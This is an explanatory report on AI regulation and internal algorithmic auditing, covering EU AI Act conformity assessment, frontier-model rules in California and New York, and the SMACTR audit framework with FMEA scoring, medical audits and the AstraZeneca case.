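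Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets the procedure according to the system's use. Providers of systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III all use internal control, which means they assess the systems themselves. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, or, where available, the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, so a medical device that already needs outside assessment will have its AI assessed at the same time.

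According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can also obtain the training data and, in some circumstances, the model itself. The bank does not undergo a comparable review before launch. The Commission may later extend review by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

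A system must undergo a new assessment after a substantial modification, which could be a heavy burden for software that changes every few weeks. However, if a system continues to learn after launch, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical file. This gives providers good reason to describe future changes broadly, so auditors have good reason to ask whether anybody tested the changes a broad description would permit.

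### What a standard changes

Harmonised standards give more detailed instructions for meeting requirements such as a "quality management system", and they can make compliance easier to prove. After the European standards bodies write a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Authorities then presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* sets out this "presumption of conformity", which an authority needs evidence to overcome.

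The first such standard deals with quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of the final version, EN 18286:2026, to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when the standard was still a draft, prEN 18286, and the Official Journal had not published its reference.

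The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the bank's data are representative or that its model is accurate. Other standards cover those questions, and the one on risk management was still a draft open for comment in May, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. The gap matters most to makers of biometric systems, who will have to use a notified body if standards for the core requirements are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place.

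### General-purpose models

The duties described so far depend on what a system is for. A model that can write code, summarise contracts and chat has no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

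The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework for managing systemic risk and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

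Under Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility within the company for assessing whether it handles systemic risk adequately, from identifying risks to monitoring them. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code gives a head of internal audit, supported by an audit department, as an example of who could hold this responsibility, but a company may choose a different arrangement and may also hire outside help.

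The Code goes further than Article 17, which doesn't require anyone to check the procedures and report to the board. It still leaves much to the signatory, which could clearly assign the job on paper to one capable person with no staff and no access to the model's test results. An auditor would have grounds to object, because the Code also asks for adequate resources.

Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited", although a provider may demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.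 The Commission may therefore read an internal report written for the board, as the FDA can now read a device maker's audit reports.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that makes both a chatbot and its underlying model will therefore usually deal with one authority, which will probably notice if the documents for the two disagree.

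### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that because companies know the most about the technology, the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it.

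A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework. The company writes the framework and is then legally bound by it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Under such a rule, Anthropic could probably have lawfully removed its pause commitment, but it could not have lawfully ignored the commitment while it was still in the framework.

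By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it left out and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An internal auditor can compare the two versions to check whether the company redacted something to protect a secret or to hide an embarrassing result.

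Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are not public, and they cover a period that a report at release would miss.

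Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for companies of this size. The law also does not require an independent audit. Singer and colleagues call it a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They support the law mainly because it should produce evidence for later policy, so its success depends on how much detail companies disclose.

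SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same report. New York's version, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A company that works in both California and New York therefore needs one incident log that lets it meet the shorter deadline.

### When companies decide whether a law applies

All these duties depend on whether the law covers the company's system, and often the company decides that itself. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, gives some evidence of what happens when companies decide. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

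The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than this and conclude that it doesn't need an audit, without having to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers do not treat the roughly 5% that posted an audit as a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot tell why the others did not. Some of those employers used no automated hiring tool, some used one that they judged to be outside the law, and some may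 have broken it. The title refers to this uncertainty.

The published audits have a related weakness. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that each group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Four-fifths is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair by that measure, but an employer with a bad result also had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to it and publish nothing.

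The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

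Those 17 are potential violations, and the auditors faced the same problem of scope as the students. But the difference between one and 17 suggests that the department was accepting too much without checking. Complaints were unlikely to make up for this, because a rejected candidate who has seen no notice has little reason to suspect that software scored her.

The AI Act handles part of this problem better. A provider may decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in the EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The bank could not use this route, because an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk under the Act. For other companies, the decision at least leaves a record that an auditor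 can challenge. The Omnibus kept the registration but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from it, so outsiders will see that a company claimed the exemption but not its full reasoning. A company that decides its software is not on the list does not register it.

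## The five stages of an end-to-end internal audit

Laws such as the AI Act require companies to keep records but give internal auditors almost no method for working through them. Raji and colleagues set out such a method, SMACTR, in 2020. It is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the audit collects or produces. Raji did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

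The audit runs alongside development and finishes before launch. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and recommend this approach.

Raji and colleagues explain the stages through an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems to order and has adopted five principles: transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. Company X tries the framework on two fictional projects. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants the camera to fire when a customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. Real child-welfare agencies have used similar tools, for example in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but Raji and colleagues did not audit any of them. They also report no test results for either invented product, so the two cases illustrate the method but don't show that it works.

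| Stage | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | Question to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, statement of principles | Auditors, with an ethics review board | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Does the idea fit the principles, and where could it do harm? |
| Mapping | Existing records, interviews | Auditors, with product and engineering staff | Stakeholder map, system map, interview findings, first FMEA | Which risks should the auditors test first? |
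| Artifact collection | Documents from development | The product team supplies them, the auditors check them | Checklist, model card, datasheet | Are the records complete enough to continue? |
| Testing | The system, its documents, the ranked risks | Auditors | Test results, ethical risk chart | Which principles does the system endanger? |
| Reflection | Everything above | Auditors and engineers, then the company's leaders | Final risk analysis, mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Launch, change, delay or cancel? |

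The framework has no formal gates between stages. The documents from each stage should help the company answer that stage's questions in the last column, and only the reflection stage ends with a decision about launch.

### Scoping

The auditors begin with the product team's requirements document and a written confirmation of the principles the product must meet. They barely work with the system itself at this stage. They ask what it is for and who it will affect, and they look for similar products, inside the company or at competitors, that have already caused problems.

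In the social impact assessment, the auditors identify the social, economic and cultural harms that the system might cause and judge how severe they would be in this particular setting. For example, a wrong guess about a child's safety could be fatal, which is far more severe than a customer missing a photo because the system misjudged a smile.

This assessment informs the ethical review, in which a board considers whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers build assumptions into a system without noticing. They also suggest asking reviewers who have reached a preliminary view whether they might later have reason to regret it.

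For the photo booth, the auditors find few risks during scoping beyond inconvenience and the chance that some customers will be left out. The child-abuse tool raises harder questions, partly because the client could use it in many ways. Using its score to choose which report a caseworker reads first is much less dangerous than using it to close reports unread. The auditors cannot assess the harm unless the requirements document specifies which use the client wants.

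A review board could reasonably reject the child-abuse tool at this stage, when stopping would cost the least. In the example, Company X takes the tool through all five stages before considering whether to reject it.

### Mapping

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the company is building the system and who is involved. The stakeholder map lists these people and what each contributed, so a later investigator can also use it to see whom to ask. A system map shows the steps of development, and an engineering overview shows how the parts fit together, which is especially useful if several models feed into one product. The auditors also read any existing records of earlier versions.

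They then interview the people closest to the work. Raji and colleagues borrow this step from studies of auditing in finance and healthcare, because decisions that are sensible locally can combine into a bad result. One engineer at Company X might choose a dataset because it is large and free, while another chooses a model because it runs on cheap hardware. The booth may then work badly for some customers, even though neither engineer intended it to.

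Interviews can also uncover value judgements behind a technical setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-welfare agency receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 200 concern children in serious danger. With a low cut-off score, the tool flags 2,000 reports, including 180 of the 200. With a high cut-off, it flags 500, including 120 of the 200. The high cut-off makes fewer mistakes overall, 460 compared with 1,840, so a team that cares about accuracy would choose it. The low cut-off would find 60 more children in serious danger but wrongly flag 1,440 more families.

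No measure of accuracy can settle whether it is better to risk more false alarms or more missed cases. False alarms overwhelm staff and can separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case can end in a child's death. Raji and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can make this choice without stating what the organisation or the engineer values. An auditor should find out who chose the cut-off and whether they knew they were trading one kind of error against the other.

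The booth's failures are less serious, but they also follow a pattern. The camera may not recognise the smiles of autistic customers, or of people from cultures where people keep a straight face in formal photographs. The design would then unintentionally exclude them.

### Ranking what could go wrong

The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) during mapping. The method dates from a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford brought it into carmaking in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). The analyst chooses the system to cover, lists the ways each part could fail, works out the causes and effects of each failure, and then scores the failure, as described in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). The scores show which failures to deal with first.

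Raji and colleagues recommend FMEA without giving a formula. The usual one is:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

Severity is how bad the failure would be, occurrence is how often it happens, and detection difficulty is how likely it is to go unnoticed. Scales vary between industries. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%. The detection scale runs from a less than one in 10,000 chance of the failure going unnoticed to a more than one in five chance.

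People can easily get the detection score backwards. It has to rise as a failure becomes harder to notice, but many tables label the column only "detection". In *ABCD* (2024), a method for turning anomalies into risk scores, the top detection score of 5 means "very high", which a hurried analyst could read as "very easy to detect". The analyst would then put the failures that are easiest to catch at the top of the list.

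An auditor might score three failures of the photo booth as follows, on scales from 1 to 5. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores the smiles of some groups of customers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Somebody steals stored pictures of customers' faces | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| The camera fires when the customer is not smiling | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

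The ignored smiles rank first largely because they are hard to notice. A customer whose picture was never taken may walk away without complaining, whereas an unwanted photo appears on the screen at once. If the auditor multiplied only the other two scores, leaving out detection, the three failures would get 9, 5 and 8, and the theft would fall to last place.

Changing one score can change the ranking, though. If a colleague thinks booth attendants would soon notice the ignored smiles and gives the ignored smiles a 2 for detection difficulty, their total drops to 18 and the theft comes first. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* warns that such scores are subjective, because reliable data on failure rates are often missing. The auditor should record the reason for each score so that someone else can dispute the 4 without redoing the whole table.

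Multiplying the scores also gives a theft of face data scored 5 × 1 × 4 the same total as a trivial, constant, hard-to-notice nuisance scored 1 × 5 × 4. The example cut-offs in *ABCD* rate totals up to 25 as low risk, so the theft would be low risk too. They rate totals up to 50 as medium and totals above 65 as high, which leaves a failure scored 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, with no rating. An auditor can guard against both problems by reading every row with a high severity score, whatever its total.

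Some researchers want software to do the scoring. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of this work, describes a project that trained machine learning models to predict risk scores from 1,532 recorded failures. This could make scores more consistent in a factory with a long history of breakdowns, but Company X has no such history for smile-triggered photo booths. And if people scored the past failures, the model would reproduce their judgement.

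FMEA also examines a system component by component, so it can miss harm that arises when every component works as intended. Suppose the child-abuse tool draws on records from public services, which poorer families use more. It flags more of these families, caseworkers visit them, and the visits create new records that raise their scores further. Because no component has failed, an analyst might find nothing to put in the table.

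The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* lists this inability to detect system-level failures among the limits of FMEA. Raji and colleagues partly address it by adding open-ended "what if" questions to the formal risk analysis. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats FMEA as complementary to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses that people want to avoid and looks for interactions that could cause them. The paper found no earlier research on what machine learning practitioners thought of using FMEA for social and ethical risks, so there was little evidence then on how well the method suited them.

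### Collecting the artifacts

In the third stage, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have written during development. They tick off each one on a checklist, which also shows whether the team followed the expected steps. If a document is missing, the auditors can have the team reconstruct it, or they can write it themselves.

The two most important documents here are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes a dataset and how people collected it. For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues reuse a real model card for a smile detector from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018).

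According to the card, when the detector reports a smile, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also misses more real smiles among men as a whole. The card recommends the detector for fun applications and younger audiences, and rules out using it to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the photos recorded only what a face looked like. A wedding photo booth is a fun application, but many of the guests may be older men, so the booth is likely to have problems.

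The card also lists what its makers did not measure. It reports no results by race or skin type, although it cites research that found unequal error rates across skin types. The auditors have to use the datasheet to learn about skin tone.

The detector was trained on CelebA, a public set of about 200,000 celebrity photos. Raji and colleagues used published studies to fill in a hypothetical datasheet for it. According to their figures, 58.1% of the faces are female, 77.8% belong to people aged 45 or under, and 85.8% are darker-skinned.

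The skin-tone figures for CelebA are reversed. Their source, an IBM study called *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), lists the dataset as 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The gender and age figures match the source, so somebody probably swapped the two skin-tone labels while copying. The IBM figures are also more plausible because lighter faces make up more than 80% of six of the eight datasets in the study's comparison. Merler and colleagues caution that the datasets use different methods to classify skin colour, so 85.8% is only a rough guide, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

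One fix that Raji and colleagues later propose for the booth is to add more photos of underrepresented people to the training data. In a real audit, a team that trusted the mistaken datasheet would collect more photos of lighter-skinned people, which would worsen the imbalance. The checklist wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would show only that the datasheet existed. The model card wouldn't reveal it either, because it has no results by skin type to compare with the datasheet.

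The auditor could easily have caught the error by comparing the datasheet's figures with the study's or by looking at some of the photos. If the datasheet were right, a random sample of 50 would include about 43 darker-skinned faces, but she would have found about seven. She can't check every number this way, but she can check the ones a decision depends on. This applies to documents that auditors write themselves as much as to those they receive from engineers.

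### Testing

The auditors now work with the system itself. They use the FMEA to choose their tests, starting with the risks they ranked highest, and add their findings to it.

Most of this stage is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. For the booth, they might use pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as the same woman smiling with her mouth open and closed. If the camera fires for only one of them, the testers learn that opening or closing the mouth can affect whether the model detects a smile. They should also test combinations of traits, since a detector can work adequately for older people and for darker-skinned people but badly for people who are both.

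For the child-abuse tool, the auditors feed in a varied set of family profiles. As with the paired loan applications, they can then change a detail that often correlates with race or poverty, such as neighbourhood or receipt of benefits, and check whether the score changes.

The auditors use these tests and the earlier interviews to draw up an ethical risk chart, which combines the likelihood and severity of each failure into a rating of high, mid or low. Raji and colleagues also call this combined rating "severity", so auditors who use their chart would avoid confusion by renaming that column.

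The chart is simpler than the FMEA formula because it needs no numbers and leaves out detection difficulty. If an auditor put the three photo-booth failures on it, the ignored smiles would have medium likelihood and medium severity, the stolen pictures low likelihood and high severity, and the unwanted photos high likelihood and low severity. She could reasonably rate all three as mid. That shared rating reflects how little she knows better than a choice between 36 and 20, and managers will understand it quickly. But engineers can't use it to decide where to start, and it omits that only the unwanted photos are easy for customers to notice. An auditor can show the chart to the company's leaders and keep the FMEA table as supporting detail.

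A more serious problem is that Raji and colleagues estimate the chart's likelihoods from how often failures occurred during adversarial testing, where testers choose inputs to provoke failures. If testers try 40 difficult faces and the detector misses 12 smiles, the failure rate among ordinary customers is probably well below 30%. It could also be higher if the testers didn't think of the faces that cause the most trouble. Adversarial tests can show that a failure is possible, but to estimate how often it will happen, the auditor also needs a sample that resembles the people who will use the booth.

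The chart for each project would include a privacy risk, since one handles records about children and the other handles faces. For the booth, Raji and colleagues add that unequal performance across groups puts the principle of justice at risk. They write that testing makes this clear, but the unequal performance is part of their hypothetical example, not a measured result.

### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from scoping and complete the risk analysis. They should also consider how people will actually use the product, because designers tend to imagine ideal use. The designers of the child-abuse tool may expect caseworkers to treat the score as one piece of information among many, but a caseworker with 60 reports to read by Friday may just follow it. Raji and colleagues cite research on criminal justice and web journalism that found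 large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms, and they want developers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

The auditors present their findings to the product team and the company's leaders. They then work with the engineers on a mitigation plan, which lists the most important risks and failed tests that the team can fix.

The photo booth goes ahead with changes. Company X could retrain the detector on more diverse photos and treat a smile as a nice pose instead of evidence that the customer is happy. The smile trigger would be off until a customer turns it on. The booth would also display a notice about how the company stores face data and obtains consent. Raji and colleagues think Company X could confidently approve the product once it meets these conditions.

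The off switch is probably the best of these measures, because it helps customers whom the detector still fails after retraining, including those nobody thought to test. The notice assuring customers that their pictures are safe is the weakest, because somebody still has to check that they are, and the notice would not make the theft in the FMEA table any less likely.

Company X may delay the child-abuse tool or cancel it. Raji and colleagues do not say which, but they call for further inquiry into whether this use of AI is ethical at all and whether the team can carry out the mitigation plan. A plan might require the client to retrain caseworkers and have a person review every closed report, and Company X should not launch the tool if neither it nor the client can carry out the plan.

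Two records complete the audit. The algorithmic design history file, modelled on medical device makers' files, collects or references the documents from all five stages. It should help provide an audit trail, in which an investigator could look up which version of the detector a booth used, what the auditors knew about the smiles it missed, and who decided that this was good enough. The summary report condenses the file for the company's leaders and compares the results with the original principles.

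Raji and colleagues want the file to demonstrate that the company followed its values and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. This framing is slightly dangerous because someone who assembles a file to demonstrate compliance has a reason to leave out a memo arguing against launch, which may be the document an investigator most needs. Raji and colleagues' other aim, reconstructing key decisions, is a better guide to what belongs in the file.

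### What the framework leaves open

SMACTR is for companies that have already decided to audit a particular system. Raji and colleagues consider choosing the system an equally important problem but do not try to solve it. They note that the choice is discretionary and depends on the industry, the company, the case and the audit team's resources. A company could therefore follow the framework faithfully for its photo booths and never apply it to its child-abuse tool.

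Choosing which products to audit by obvious risk would help, but it can miss less visible problems. The booth in Raji and colleagues' example looks harmless at first, and a company with few auditors would probably skip it, but the audit finds excluded customers and a store of sensitive face data. They allow a lighter version of the process for such cases, though they do not specify which steps a company can drop. One sensible arrangement would be a short scoping review of every product, with the later stages reserved for those that raise concerns.

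The framework also doesn't define an acceptable result, such as how large a gap between groups is tolerable when the detector misses more smiles in one than in another. Raji and colleagues raise this question themselves, noting that safety engineers usually tolerate risks below a set threshold and hoping that people will develop similar standards for ethics. Until then, they want companies to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which is open to interpretation. The imaginary bank wrote down a limit of two percentage points before it tested its loan model. Company X has no such limit, so one auditor could approve the retrained smile detector and another could reject it on the same test results.

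Independence is the hardest of the open problems. Since an internal auditor shares her employer's interests, Raji and colleagues advise her to be mindful of her own biases and the company's, but they put more trust in a fixed procedure. They cite surveys of tax audits which suggest that companies are more willing to accept the results if the method is established and vetted. A fixed procedure also makes it easier to see when an auditor has skipped a step. It is less useful against an auditor who completes every step but scores a risk too low to keep a Monday launch on schedule, for example by giving the ignored smiles a 2 for detection difficulty.

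Parts of the framework make it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor who writes a missing datasheet and then relies on it is checking her own work. The same is true of an auditor who helps design the mitigation plan and later judges whether it succeeded. A company with more than one auditor can reduce this conflict by giving the later check to someone who had no part in the earlier work.

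The audit also describes a system at one point in time. Raji and colleagues recommend continued adversarial testing after launch, but most of their process comes before it. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) compares SMACTR with 12 other frameworks and proposes an automated alternative. It argues that occasional audits of documents cannot keep pace with AI agents, which act on their own and can behave differently from one run to the next.

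Under the framework, the auditor can recommend that Company X cancel the child-abuse screening tool and record her reasons in the design history file, but the company's leaders decide whether to launch it.

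## How the five-stage framework has been used and criticised

The best evidence of how such audits work outside the fictional Company X comes from a trial of a hospital version of SMACTR on a fracture detector, and from an audit that the drug company AstraZeneca commissioned of its own AI work. A procedure called capAI applies similar ideas to the EU AI Act, but there is very little public record of its use.

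### A hospital version

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) keeps SMACTR's five stages but divides the work differently. Because a hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain it, the paper assigns some tasks to the developers, who can change the model, and others to the clinicians, who can change only when and how they rely on it.

Scoping is simpler than at Company X because medical AI systems share a broad purpose. The auditors write down what the system is for and what it should improve, and name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as hospitals already do for surgery on the wrong limb. During mapping, they trace the patient's path through the hospital before and after the AI produces its output, since staff later in that path may catch an error or act on it.

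In the worked example, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who helped to design the framework, audited a system that looks for hip fractures in medical images. She scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for occurrence. She left out detection difficulty because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same detection score and the ranking would hardly have changed. Liu and colleagues warn against using the total score as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

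The detector was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. When Oakden-Rayner looked through the errors one by one, she noticed that many of the patients had abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled such cases in the data, so the audit team labelled them all and found that the detector was wrong in half of them.

An average can easily hide a problem of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 patients in 1,000 have abnormal bones and the detector gets five of them wrong. If it also makes 20 errors among the other 990, its overall error rate is still only 2.5%. The audit also found that the detector missed at least one extremely obvious fracture and, as The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports, caught a smaller share of fractures at its preset cut-off score.

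Liu and colleagues give a similar example from chest X-rays. A model for spotting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 on those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed.

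These results are the best evidence that the testing stage can find something important that a headline figure misses. They don't show how an audit fares under commercial pressure, because the hip-fracture audit was preclinical and no hospital had to give up a working system. Small subgroups also give unreliable numbers, and Liu and colleagues advise confirming findings from them in a larger sample.

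Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, published a plan to test the framework by auditing DERM, a tool that helps to sort patients with suspected skin cancer at a Birmingham hospital trust. They also intended to ask staff whether the audit helped them to detect and report safety problems. *Over 81,000 patients assessed across the UK*, an undated page from DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, says that the researchers had been applying the framework and would share the results with the National Health Service later that year. Neither document contains results.

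### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca's board published principles for data and AI in November 2020. In late 2021, the company had a professional services firm check how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which he and Floridi disclose as a possible source of bias.

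Although outsiders did the audit, AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it and the company's own decision-makers were its audience. An internal auditor would therefore have faced much the same difficulties.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI in general, then examined selected projects in depth through interviews and documents. They did not test any models, read any code or inspect any datasets, so in SMACTR's terms they did the mapping and collected artifacts but skipped the testing. This puzzled some staff, one of whom told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

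AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what counted as AI. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistics. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared more paperwork for systems that already worked well. The company settled the matter with a list of examples, which exempted an ordinary statistical test during data analysis but not an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial.

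The examples helped teams see whether the principles applied to them, but the company still had no inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore had to rely on the business units to choose which projects to examine closely.

AstraZeneca's suppliers were another obstacle. Asking teams how they had collected and cleaned their training data worked for systems built in-house, but when the auditors asked about data held by an outside partner, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data."

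The audit changed some behaviour before it began. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business units set up procedures so that they would have something to show the auditors. But about four full-time staff had coordinated AI governance for a company of 76,000 people during 2020 and 2021, and when the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained the principles. Staff could change their own teams' routines much more easily than they could reach the rest of the company or get data from a supplier.

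Mökander and Floridi studied the difficulties of the audit and did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. The case therefore shows that a large company can audit its processes, and roughly what that costs, but not whether patients benefited.

### capAI and the draft AI Act

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, including Mökander, 2022) is a procedure for providers that certify their own high-risk systems under the AI Act. Its core is a 40-item internal review protocol that follows a system from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. Each item has a named respondent: the top manager responsible for AI, the product owner, the project manager or the data scientist.

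The company keeps the completed protocol confidential, though it may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. It sends a short datasheet to the EU's public database and can publish a scorecard for customers that summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

Naming a respondent makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has done the work. But the evidence that *capAI* requests is sometimes thin. For example, the top manager confirms that the company has communicated its values to the staff on AI projects by supplying a short description of how it did so. An AstraZeneca manager could have written an accurate description while parts of the company remained unaware of the guidance. An auditor would learn more by asking a few engineers what the values are.

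The procedure is also out of date. It was designed for the draft Act, and its March 2022 version lists fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for most breaches, which is more than the final law sets. A company using it now would have to check every item against the Act as amended in July 2026.

An undated page on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that firms were helping to validate capAI, but gives no results. In the bachelor's thesis *CompAI*, Van Schaik (2023) turned the procedure into software and demonstrated it to one person at each of two Dutch companies. The product manager at BUKO, which runs traffic measures for roadworks, gave the software 87.5 out of 100 for usability but saw no value in investing in it until the law applied. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so other companies may well reason the same way.

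### How common such audits are

Published examples of a company taking its own product through all five SMACTR stages seem rare. Companies may conduct such audits privately, so this is weak evidence about how many take place. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

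More recent work uses parts of the approach or applies it to a different problem. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that builds its own algorithms and, since spring 2024, has written a monitoring plan for each one, including an analysis of risks and hazards. DNV's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* describes how the company applied the Act to a system that helps prevent cable failures. DNV advises others to first ask whether their system is AI, a question that had divided AstraZeneca.

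*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports on an outside audit of the social network's published code, which covers only part of the system. The paper notes that SMACTR assumes cooperation from the developer. The auditors had no access to X's engineers or its undisclosed settings, so they listed the dead ends they reached where an internal auditor would have had documents and interviews.

For their own study, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools, a term they use broadly enough to include checklists and statements of principle. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit that each one supports:

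| What the tools help auditors to do | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Set and manage standards | 184 |
| Measure and explain performance | 116 |
| Discover harms and choose what to audit | 43 |
| Collect data about a system's behaviour | 42 |
| Press for change afterwards | 13 |
| Get controlled access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicate the results | 2 |

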